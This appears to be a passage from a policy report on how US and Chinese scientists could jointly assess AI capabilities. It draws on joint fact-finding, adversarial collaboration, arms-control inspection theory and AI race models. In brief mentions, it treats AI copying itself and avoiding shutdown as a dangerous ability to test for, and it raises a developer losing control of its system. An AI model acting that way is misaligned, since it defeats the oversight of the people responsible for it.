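The order is only approximate, because the right evidence depends on the claim. A direct test is best for checking a boast, whereas a chip count may be more useful when a delegation claims to have nothing better than its public models. Each entry should also include the date, the version of the system and how the testers set it up. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as developers change their systems.

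Grading claims is politically sensitive. Claims about unreleased models matter most to governments and will often get the lowest grade, so a delegation may feel that the inquiry is calling it dishonest. Low grades should be easier to accept if the inquiry uses the same grades for both countries' claims and explains beforehand that a low grade reflects how well a claim has been checked, not the speaker's honesty.

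## Reaching a joint conclusion from the same evidence

Two delegations can share every test score and still disagree about what the scores mean. In 1959, American and Soviet seismologists fitted different lines to data from the same five explosions. Mediators in environmental disputes and psychologists with rival theories have tried to solve this problem, and their results suggest how much agreement to expect from a joint AI inquiry.

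### Joint fact-finding in environmental disputes

Lawsuits and public hearings encourage each side to bring its own scientists, whose testimony tends to cancel out. Joint fact-finding, which Ehrmann and Stinson described in 1999, is meant to prevent this. Karl, Susskind and Wallace (2007), in *A Dialogue, Not a Diatribe*, explain how it usually works. A public agency with the power to decide invites everyone who has a stake in the decision. The participants choose a professional mediator, turn their dispute into questions that research can answer, and agree on the experts and the methods. The experts stay to discuss what their results mean. The mediator then drafts a single text for everyone to amend, so that the sides don't write competing reports. Consensus means the support of an overwhelming majority, and the group's own rules define what counts as one.

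One of their cases began in the early 1990s, when a television programme called four towns in Maine "Cancer Valley" and suggested that the local paper mill might be to blame. The mill employed about 35 per cent of the region's workers. In 1994 residents and environmental agencies formed a coalition to investigate. The federal agency funded the work because nobody would have considered the mill's money neutral. Early meetings were so confrontational that the agency brought in mediators.

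The members had trouble finding an epidemiologist everyone trusted, and then disagreed about what to ask. Some wanted to know whether cancer was unusually common in the towns, and others wanted to know whether the mill had caused it. They settled on the first question, partly because a member trained in epidemiology, who represented people who preferred the second, helped persuade them. The members then couldn't agree on what the results meant, and neither could the outside reviewers they consulted.

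The coalition's final report, a newsletter sent to every household, gave a range of interpretations. Nine of the ten members of the technical subcommittee had approved its findings, and the tenth wrote a letter explaining his concerns. The coalition never established whether the towns had a cancer cluster or whether the mill was responsible.

Karl and colleagues count this as a success, because the residents learned to work together and the towns gained health screening and other measures against cancer. Governments that wanted to know what a rival's AI could do would be less satisfied with that outcome. But the coalition did avoid claiming more than its evidence supported, which is hard when neighbours have died.

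In another of their cases, conservation groups were threatening to sue over a flood-control project on the Guadalupe River in California. The groups and the project's sponsors agreed on criteria for judging the alternatives, then appointed a technical subcommittee to compare them. Within seven months everyone had accepted a plan. The sponsors paid the mediators, but a contract made the mediators answerable to the whole group.

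*Joint Fact-Finding in Practice* (Schenk, Vogel and colleagues, 2016) describes a more mixed outcome in Rotterdam, where managers of roads, electricity, gas and wastewater studied what a flood would do to their networks. The managers generally accepted the analysis, partly because the researchers were candid about their assumptions. They learned that each network was fairly robust by itself but that failures could spread between networks. Time and money ran out before they could work out the implications for policy, and some participants thought the results had little value without a full written report. Rotterdam was also an easier case than Maine because most of the participants had no history of conflict.

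The evidence for joint fact-finding comes largely from people who practise or promote it. Karl and colleagues chose three successful cases, and one member of Schenk's team had helped to run the Rotterdam project. Schenk and colleagues also found relatively few examples in practice. Rival states would have less reason to cooperate than most participants in these projects did, because no agency has the power to decide for the United States and China if they fail to agree.

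### What a consensus can hide

*Is Consensus an Appropriate Basis for Regulatory Policy?*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that seeking consensus harms policy in at least six ways. For example, participants may prefer easy questions to important ones, write imprecisely, or settle for the least that everybody can accept. *Building Sector-Based Consensus* (Coglianese and Allen, 2003) found that when the US Environmental Protection Agency's Common Sense Initiative fell behind in the 1990s, participants turned to training manuals and case studies, on which they could agree, and left more significant issues alone. Participants in an AI inquiry might likewise agree on a glossary but never discuss unreleased models.

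Imprecise wording can hide a disagreement. Suppose both delegations accept the sentence "AI makes a significant contribution to research at leading laboratories". The Americans may take this to mean that AI does 15 per cent of the work, and the Chinese that it does 60 per cent. The chair can check by asking each member to write down privately the percentage they had in mind. If the answers fall into two groups, the members have agreed on the wording but not on how much AI contributes.

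Averages can hide the same disagreement. If six members put the chance that a system exists at 10 per cent and the other six at 70 per cent, a joint estimate of 40 per cent does not match any member's view.

Delegations may also trade concessions, as diplomats do. At the 1958 conference on nuclear tests, the experts' discussion of how many listening posts a network needed looked partly like bargaining. In an AI inquiry, one delegation might accept a milder sentence about its rival's chips in return for a milder one about its own models. Readers of the final text alone could not tell which sentences reflected the evidence and which had been traded. Members can make such deals harder by voting on each finding separately and giving written reasons for any change.

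Bengio and colleagues avoided the problem in their international report because government nominees could only advise. The writers had full discretion over its content, and the chair took final responsibility. This makes it hard for a government to delay one sentence in order to change another. But no government has to accept the report's findings either, whereas the point of a joint inquiry is that scientists from both countries sign its findings.

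### Opponents who design the test together

Adversarial collaboration starts from a narrower disagreement. The best-known example, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), examined a common error. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Some then estimate how many of 100 women like her are bank tellers, and others estimate how many are feminist bank tellers. The second number can't be larger, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but people often give a larger estimate for it.

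Daniel Kahneman thought this happened because Linda fits the popular image of a feminist bank teller better than that of a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig thought that some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to include women who were only one or the other. Hertwig predicted that the error would disappear if the question said "bank tellers and are feminists", and Kahneman predicted that it would remain. They designed an experiment together, and Barbara Mellers, acting as arbiter, collected the data.

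| Experiment | Average estimate for "bank tellers" | Average estimate for "bank tellers and are feminists" | Who proposed the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: people also judged one unrelated category | 24.6 | 40.2 | Both |
| 2: no other categories | 21.4 | 21.8 | Hertwig |
| 3: people ranked and judged five other categories | 14.3 | 22.8 | Kahneman |

The first result favoured Kahneman. Each man could then propose one more experiment, and each got the result he wanted from his own. Kahneman wrote that the experiments had "conclusively rejected" Hertwig's explanation in two of the three cases, while Hertwig thought it was too early to dismiss it. But Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that the error disappears under some conditions. Neither had expected the unrelated categories to matter so much. The same could easily happen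 in an AI inquiry, with each delegation getting the answer it wants under the test conditions it prefers.

The replication catalogue FORRT lists one later repetition, from 2021, of *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* and rates the outcome as mixed. The conjunction error appeared again with Linda but not with a second character, and the results didn't support Hertwig's explanation.

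The three researchers also published a protocol, under which participants should say in advance what results would change their minds at least a little, and the arbiter should record this so that nobody can misremember it later. The arbiter also keeps the data and may publish with one side if the other withdraws, so a disappointed participant can't bury the result. The researchers had thought the method was new, but they acknowledged in an *Erratum* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had done something similar earlier.

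Opponents who finish an adversarial collaboration seldom win each other over. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, contacted 87 scholars who had taken part in one, and 29 replied, from 13 projects. About 34 per cent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift and 41 per cent said it was complicated. One scholar said of people's minds, "They just open them a little wider." None said that the results had favoured the other side, which can't have been true of every project where the results favoured one side.

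Nearly all the respondents would collaborate this way again, and most rated the work above their other research. But all of them came from projects that had reached or nearly reached publication, so we can learn little from the survey about collaborations that broke down. Delegates whose government ordered them to attend might also behave quite differently from scholars who volunteered.

More recent projects have also tended to split a question into parts rather than declare one side right. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) used two studies with 6,181 American participants to test whether conservatives, extremists or neither are slower to change their beliefs in response to evidence. Its subtitle gives the result as "the answer depends on the question". The lecture *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working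 memory* warns that one or two joint experiments will not end a decade-long dispute. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, have tried using AI to help with the process, though American and Chinese delegations might struggle to agree on whose model to use.

### Twenty-two people who disagreed about AI risk

In April and May 2023, researchers applied the method to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were specialists. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median time spent on the project was 31 hours for the worried group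 and 80 hours for the sceptics.

The worried group's median estimate of the risk fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Even these shifts overstate the effect of the discussion, because three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so in response to policymakers and the public paying more attention to the risk since the release of GPT-4.

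The participants also looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that knowing the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) later tested another way of finding informative questions, by asking experts to draw up linked series of forecasts.

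The two groups expected similar things in the short term and disagreed mostly about the long term. They started from different assumptions about how fast the world changes and how far to trust long chains of argument. Better measurements in 2023 would not have settled their disagreement. An inquiry into what a system can do today has a better chance of reaching a joint conclusion, provided that it doesn't start forecasting the next decade.

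### Which devices have evidence behind them

The most common method in these projects is for participants to state in advance what would change their minds. This lets others see if they later move the threshold, though it doesn't force them to change their minds. A change is easier to see when the threshold is a number. In *Students' motives for restricting academic freedom*, a recent adversarial collaboration, one side registered beforehand that it would consider 20 per cent support for restrictions a problem, though the researchers admit the figure is somewhat arbitrary.

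Asking each side for predictions can also lead people to choose the wrong test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on a collaboration between rival theories of consciousness, explains that researchers may have to choose experiments for which every theory makes a prediction, and that these sometimes test only marginal parts of the theories. Two AI delegations might choose a coding test because both can predict the scores, even though they disagree about AI's ability to do research.

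Sealed estimates keep the first or most senior speaker from influencing everyone else. Suppose ten members each estimate a score with independent errors of about 20 points. The average of their sealed estimates will typically be off by about 6 points. If the first member speaks aloud and each of the others moves halfway towards that figure, the average will typically be off by about 11, although the members will seem to agree more. If members also give ranges, the chair can use questions whose answers are later known to check whether a delegation is overconfident. Sealing can't remove a bias that a whole delegation shares, but it can reveal one, because the estimates will cluster by country.

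The evidence for hiding country labels is mostly indirect. In the bargaining experiments, people judged the lawsuit more evenly if they didn't yet know which side they were on, though the effect may be small. Isch and colleagues heard from an arbiter in an adversarial collaboration who avoided learning which experimental condition was which until she had analysed the data and written up the results. Scorers in an AI inquiry could likewise assess the work of two systems without being told which country each came from. They might still guess the country from the language or style, and nobody can hide it when the evidence is a list of chip purchases.

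Arguing the other side's case works less well than its popularity suggests. Listing the weaknesses in their own case helped students bargaining over a lawsuit, but similar instructions didn't help students acting as expert witnesses. In the study of AI risk, each group could summarise the other's arguments well but hardly changed its own views. The exercise is worth an afternoon because it exposes misunderstandings, but it shouldn't be expected to produce agreement.

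The environmental cases favour a neutral chair for running meetings and drafting text, but a neutral chair may be less credible when passing on confidential information. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in 2003 that a mediator who only wants peace will tell each side that its opponent is determined to fight, whether or not this is true, because the warning encourages concessions. He concluded that a state should give such a warning more weight if it comes from a mediator who is openly on its side.

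Suppose the chair of an AI inquiry has seen an American company's secret results and tells the Chinese delegation not to worry about them. If she is known to care above all about preventing a race, she would say this whatever she had seen. The delegation would find the same words much more reassuring from an adviser who wants China to stay on its guard. An inquiry could therefore have a neutral chair run its procedure and let each delegation send someone it trusts to examine confidential evidence. Kydd's argument is theoretical, and an adviser who is too wary may never report good news.

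Recording dissent stops a majority from hiding disagreement, though it doesn't reduce it. It also makes it harder for one member to block a report. The Maine subcommittee, for example, could publish without its tenth member's approval. A government might abuse the right to dissent by telling its delegates to reject everything. The protocol of Mellers and colleagues sets a length limit for separate statements in advance. An inquiry could also require dissenters to name the finding they reject and the evidence that would persuade them to accept it.

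### An invented inquiry, from question to final paragraph

Suppose the American and Chinese governments permit an inquiry into whether either country has an unreleased system that can do most of an AI laboratory's research unaided. Six scientists from each country take part, and a chair from a third country keeps the data.

Nobody can test the question as it stands, so the members spend the first month on definitions. They collect 400 tasks from finished research projects, half from each country, and record how many hours people spent on each. They define "most" as more than half of those hours, because counting tasks could mislead. If 70 short tasks took 5 hours each and 30 long ones took 100 hours each, a system that completed all the short ones and four of the long ones would have done 74 per cent of the tasks but only 22 per cent of the work. They define "unaided" as receiving no help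 from anyone after being given the written assignment. Several members point out that the list leaves out deciding what to study, so they will have to acknowledge in the report that it covers only part of research.

Before any test, each member seals an estimate, with a range, of the chance that each country has such a system. The members also agree on how to interpret the scores. Examiners will draw 100 tasks for each system, with each task's chance of selection proportional to its length, so that the share of tasks completed estimates the share of the listed work, measured in hours, that the system can do. If the whole margin of error around that estimate lies above 50 per cent, the report will state that the system can do most of the listed work. Otherwise, it will state only that the test did not show this.

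One company in each country lets the examiners test a frozen unreleased system. Scorers from both delegations mark the results without knowing which system produced them. The American system completes 46 tasks and the Chinese system 38, each with a margin of error of about ten points. Auditors whom both delegations accept then read the two companies' project records and find that staff still directed most experiments. This is evidence of how the companies used their systems, which may have been able to do more.

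Some Chinese members now want to write that the American system "may already do most research", and some Americans want to write that neither system can do most research. The rule they agreed on allows neither sentence. Later, one delegation offers to drop a complaint about companies that refused access if the other drops a similar one. The chair keeps both complaints because both are accurate.

The members submit new sealed estimates. For an American system, the American delegation's median has fallen from 30 to 25 per cent and the Chinese delegation's from 55 to 50. For a Chinese system, the American delegation's median ends at 15 per cent and the Chinese delegation's at 10. The report prints all four final figures as opinions, separately from the findings, and doesn't average them.

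| Status | American systems | Chinese systems |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | One unreleased system completed 46 of 100 tasks (margin 36–56) | One unreleased system completed 38 of 100 tasks (margin 28–48) |
| Supported by records | Staff directed most experiments at the company tested | Staff directed most experiments at the company tested |
| Only asserted | Two other companies say they have nothing better than their public models | Two other companies say they have nothing better than their public models |
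| Unknown | What companies that refused access and state institutes have; whether better preparation would raise the score | What companies that refused access and state institutes have; whether better preparation would raise the score |

The report's final paragraph reads:

> We tested one unreleased system from each country. The tests did not show that either system can do most of the research on our list unaided, but they cannot rule this out. Two other companies in each country told us that they have nothing better than their public models, but we could not check this. We do not know what the remaining companies and the state institutes have. Eleven of us accept this paragraph. The twelfth believes that our list leaves out too much of research to support any finding, but would accept one if a second test that also covered choosing research problems gave similar results.

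## Secrecy, and whether accurate knowledge makes rivals safer

The invented inquiry published two scores, 46 for an American system and 38 for a Chinese one, so each government learned more about the other's AI. The case for joint inquiries rests on the assumption that this helps both. Fearon's theory supports that assumption, since rivals who agree about their relative strength can reach a settlement more easily. But a country may have to reveal valuable secrets to prove its strength, and competitors who learn the truth about each other may take more risks.

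### What an inspection gives away

Arms races are expensive, and a country can prove it is keeping to an agreed limit by letting inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why governments seldom do this. Fear of cheating can't fully explain it, because thorough inspection would remove that fear. In their model, rivals could always reach a deal if inspectors learned only whether a country was cheating, however tempting it was to cheat.

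Inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. If they search a base for banned weapons, they also see how well it is defended. An agreement therefore has to give inspectors enough access to make cheating too risky, but not so much that their own government would do better to break the deal and use what they learned to attack or to arm more effectively.

Suppose an inspection needs at least a 70 per cent chance of detecting cheating to deter a country from it, but any inspection with more than a 50 per cent chance would reveal enough to make attacking that country worthwhile. No level of access is then acceptable to both sides, so they arm, although both would have preferred a deal. If a better instrument raised the safe limit from 50 to 80 per cent, any inspection with a 70 to 80 per cent chance of detection would work.

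Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies, where limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because its military stocks were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". France relied on a British guarantee against German attack, and British officials feared that France would lose faith in the guarantee if it saw how low the stocks were.

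The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how narrower inspections can help. American negotiators first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They chose more limited checks instead, including a factory sensor that showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles.

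Coe and Vaynman also use their theory to explain why Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact plotters. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so inspecting it would have exposed his bodyguards' methods. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons.

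The Duelfer report put more weight on Saddam's fear of Iran. Coe and Vaynman reject that explanation, citing research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for it. Rejecting it goes too far, because Saddam gave the explanation himself to an FBI interviewer, though a prisoner's account of his own motives is weak evidence. He may well have feared both Iran and a coup, and either fear could have led Iraq to act as if it were hiding weapons after it had disarmed.

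### How much an AI inquiry would expose

An inspector can see a finished missile without learning how to build one. AI secrets are easier to obtain, because an engineer may be able to explain a training method in a few minutes, and a thief can copy a finished model. Even a demonstration may help a rival by proving that something is possible.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, identify two properties that make a technology harder to inspect safely. If its military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need to see more. If it is closely integrated into the armed forces and the economy, they will learn more about things they weren't sent to inspect. General-purpose AI is difficult in both respects, since the same model can repair a company's software and look for weaknesses in a rival's.

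*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to data centres, where the same chips may serve commercial products and military programmes. Records that show whether a training run stayed below an agreed size may also show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly its country could mobilise computing power. A rival can store the records and analyse them later with better AI. Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a country to share less, and the resulting doubt leads its rival to demand more access.

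One reply is that inspectors do not need to see much. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, and Bucknall and colleagues note that the country below could examine the aircraft first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could visit only the largest data centres and check randomly chosen chips or racks. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work while protecting models, data and code, but many of the technologies they describe do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work are the closest to ready.

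Another reply is that the checks needn't be very reliable. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers an agreement not to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly everything. Katzke and Futerman think a race to build it would be so dangerous that each country would rather hold back if the other did too. Suppose each country values mutual restraint at 10, a race between them at 1, racing alone at 2, and holding back alone at 0. A country then does better to hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival is doing the same. But if racing alone is worth 9, the chance must exceed one in two, so the argument depends on how little a country would gain by winning. Katzke and Futerman also think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

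A country accused of overstating its AI capabilities can disprove the charge with tests that reveal little about how its system works. A charge of understatement is much harder to disprove for a country with good reasons for secrecy, because the development records, chip accounts and staff interviews that might rule out a stronger hidden system reveal much more.

### When the truth makes a race more dangerous

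Even if an inquiry could establish both sides' capabilities without exposing other secrets, that knowledge might not make them safer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.4, its AI has a 40 per cent chance of working safely and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

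A safe success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. How much a team values a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two laboratories have an enmity of 1, and each one's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The stronger laboratory is at 0.8. If each knows only its own capability, it does best to set its safety level at half that capability, so the stronger one chooses 0.4. An inquiry then shows that its rival is at 0.7. The rival would score 0.7 if it took no precautions, so the stronger laboratory has to cut its safety level to 0.1 to stay ahead. The chance of disaster rises from 60 to 90 per cent. If the inquiry had shown the rival to be at 0.2, the stronger laboratory could have raised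 its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster would have fallen to 40 per cent.

The next table uses their formulas to give the average chance of disaster across all possible capabilities. The wider the range of capabilities, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

| Two laboratories | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capability from 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
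| Enmity 1, capability from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capability from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest state in the model, but a laboratory that tests its own systems can't remain completely ignorant. An inquiry changes what rivals know about each other, so the last two columns matter most. Disclosure makes no difference on average in the first row, raises the danger in the second and lowers it in the third, where the laboratories are less hostile. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

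Luck plays no part in their model, because the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let the weaker side win sometimes. They call a race decisive if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning, and find that disclosure lowers the risk unless the race is highly decisive. In one of their examples, disclosure becomes harmful once a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 per cent chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives about 95 per cent.

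Disclosing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. A weak competitor that knows only its own capability may cut corners in a race it has almost no chance of winning, and learning how far behind it is can stop it. But two competitors that find they are close may both cut corners to get ahead. This second effect is weaker when luck plays a large part in who wins, because cutting corners then improves their chances only slightly. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect luck to matter most in new fields and in the early stages of research.

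They use Sputnik to illustrate the danger of a close race. President Eisenhower did not treat the American satellite programme as urgent until the Soviet launch. They contrast this with South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race, though a secret nuclear arsenal is a doubtful example of safety. Both cases fit the theory, but they were chosen to illustrate it and don't test it.

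In both models, a country that learns it is far behind can only adjust its precautions, but a real government could also steal the technology or attack. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of a role-playing game about an AI race. Players often stole models or technical secrets, and the losing bloc often used military force to keep the winner from deploying its system. This is weak evidence about governments, because players risk nothing real, but it is a reason to doubt that a wide gap always calms rivals.

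According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, *Safety Not Guaranteed* uses another model to show that a wider gap raises the risk between very hostile rivals and lowers it between less hostile ones. Accurate knowledge might also make a bargain possible. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the rewards for leading are high, the bargain works only for some sizes of gap, so negotiators would need to know roughly how large the gap was.

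American and Chinese developers already know that their public models are only months apart, so an inquiry that found their unreleased models equally close would probably change their behaviour less than the example of the two laboratories suggests. Discovering a large hidden lead would surprise them more, but theoretical models of AI races differ on whether it would make the race safer.

### What false beliefs cost

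In these models, a team that doesn't know its rival's capability still judges the odds correctly, but misstatement can leave a government both confident and wrong. Belief in a missile gap that did not exist contributed to the American missile build-up of the 1960s. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the American bomb project during the Second World War, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think uncertainty about Germany's progress helps explain why the project put speed before safety. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

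False beliefs can also make a country too confident. Britain's secrecy between the wars let France keep relying on a guarantee that British officials feared would look worthless if anyone inspected their forces. This secrecy may have helped keep the peace for a time, but it also gave France less reason to prepare for a war in which British help might fall short.

Concealment can do damage long after the truth emerges. Iraq lied to hide most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected and exposed it. American analysts then expected Iraq to be good at hiding things, so in 2002 they disbelieved its true denials and concluded that it had weapons programmes, despite finding no direct evidence of them.

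An AI agreement could fail in the same way. Suppose two countries agree to pause development after each reports that its best system completes about 40 of 100 tasks. An employee then reveals that one country had a system that completed 70. The other country would probably abandon the pause, and would have little reason to believe the next score it heard, even if it was accurate.

History may make secrecy look worse than it is, because a race that secrecy prevented leaves far fewer records than a needless build-up. Even so, disclosure does harm in the race models mainly when hostile competitors are closely matched and a small lead matters greatly, while false beliefs have done harm in a much wider range of situations. An inquiry should therefore try to establish the truth, but it need not publish every detail.

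### What to leave out, and who should decide

Methods are the easiest thing to leave out, because readers can learn that a system completed a set of research tasks without learning how engineers trained it. An inquiry should also withhold the layout and security arrangements of data centres, along with any software flaws the tests uncovered.

To avoid revealing which of two close competitors is slightly ahead, the inquiry could withhold exact rankings and report only whether each system reached an agreed standard, such as completing half the listed work. This wouldn't help if both governments privately received the exact scores and passed them to their laboratories. It would also fail if the inquiry published rankings only when the gap was wide, because readers would infer a close race whenever no ranking appeared. The members therefore have to decide what to withhold before they see any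 results, and their report should say what kinds of information they left out.

Developers shouldn't have the final say over what stays secret. Anthropic's redactions, for example, left outsiders unable to check METR's conclusion. Giving governments all the information isn't enough either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty whose technical body could not withhold any information from the United States. Officials would then not have to depend on someone else's summary, but a foreign developer would have good reason to keep its secrets from such a body. A neutral third party could filter the information, though Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides would have to trust it to report cheating and to keep out spies.

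Daley suggests a panel that both sides trust, which would protect sensitive methods but release its conclusions and their margins of uncertainty. This seems the best arrangement for a joint inquiry. Before testing starts, both governments could approve the panel's members and rules, and clear the subjects their scientists may legally discuss. A developer could ask the panel to withhold a method, but not an unwelcome finding. The rules should also cover emergencies. If the panel found that a developer could not control its system, both governments would need to know at once, even if telling them revealed who was ahead.
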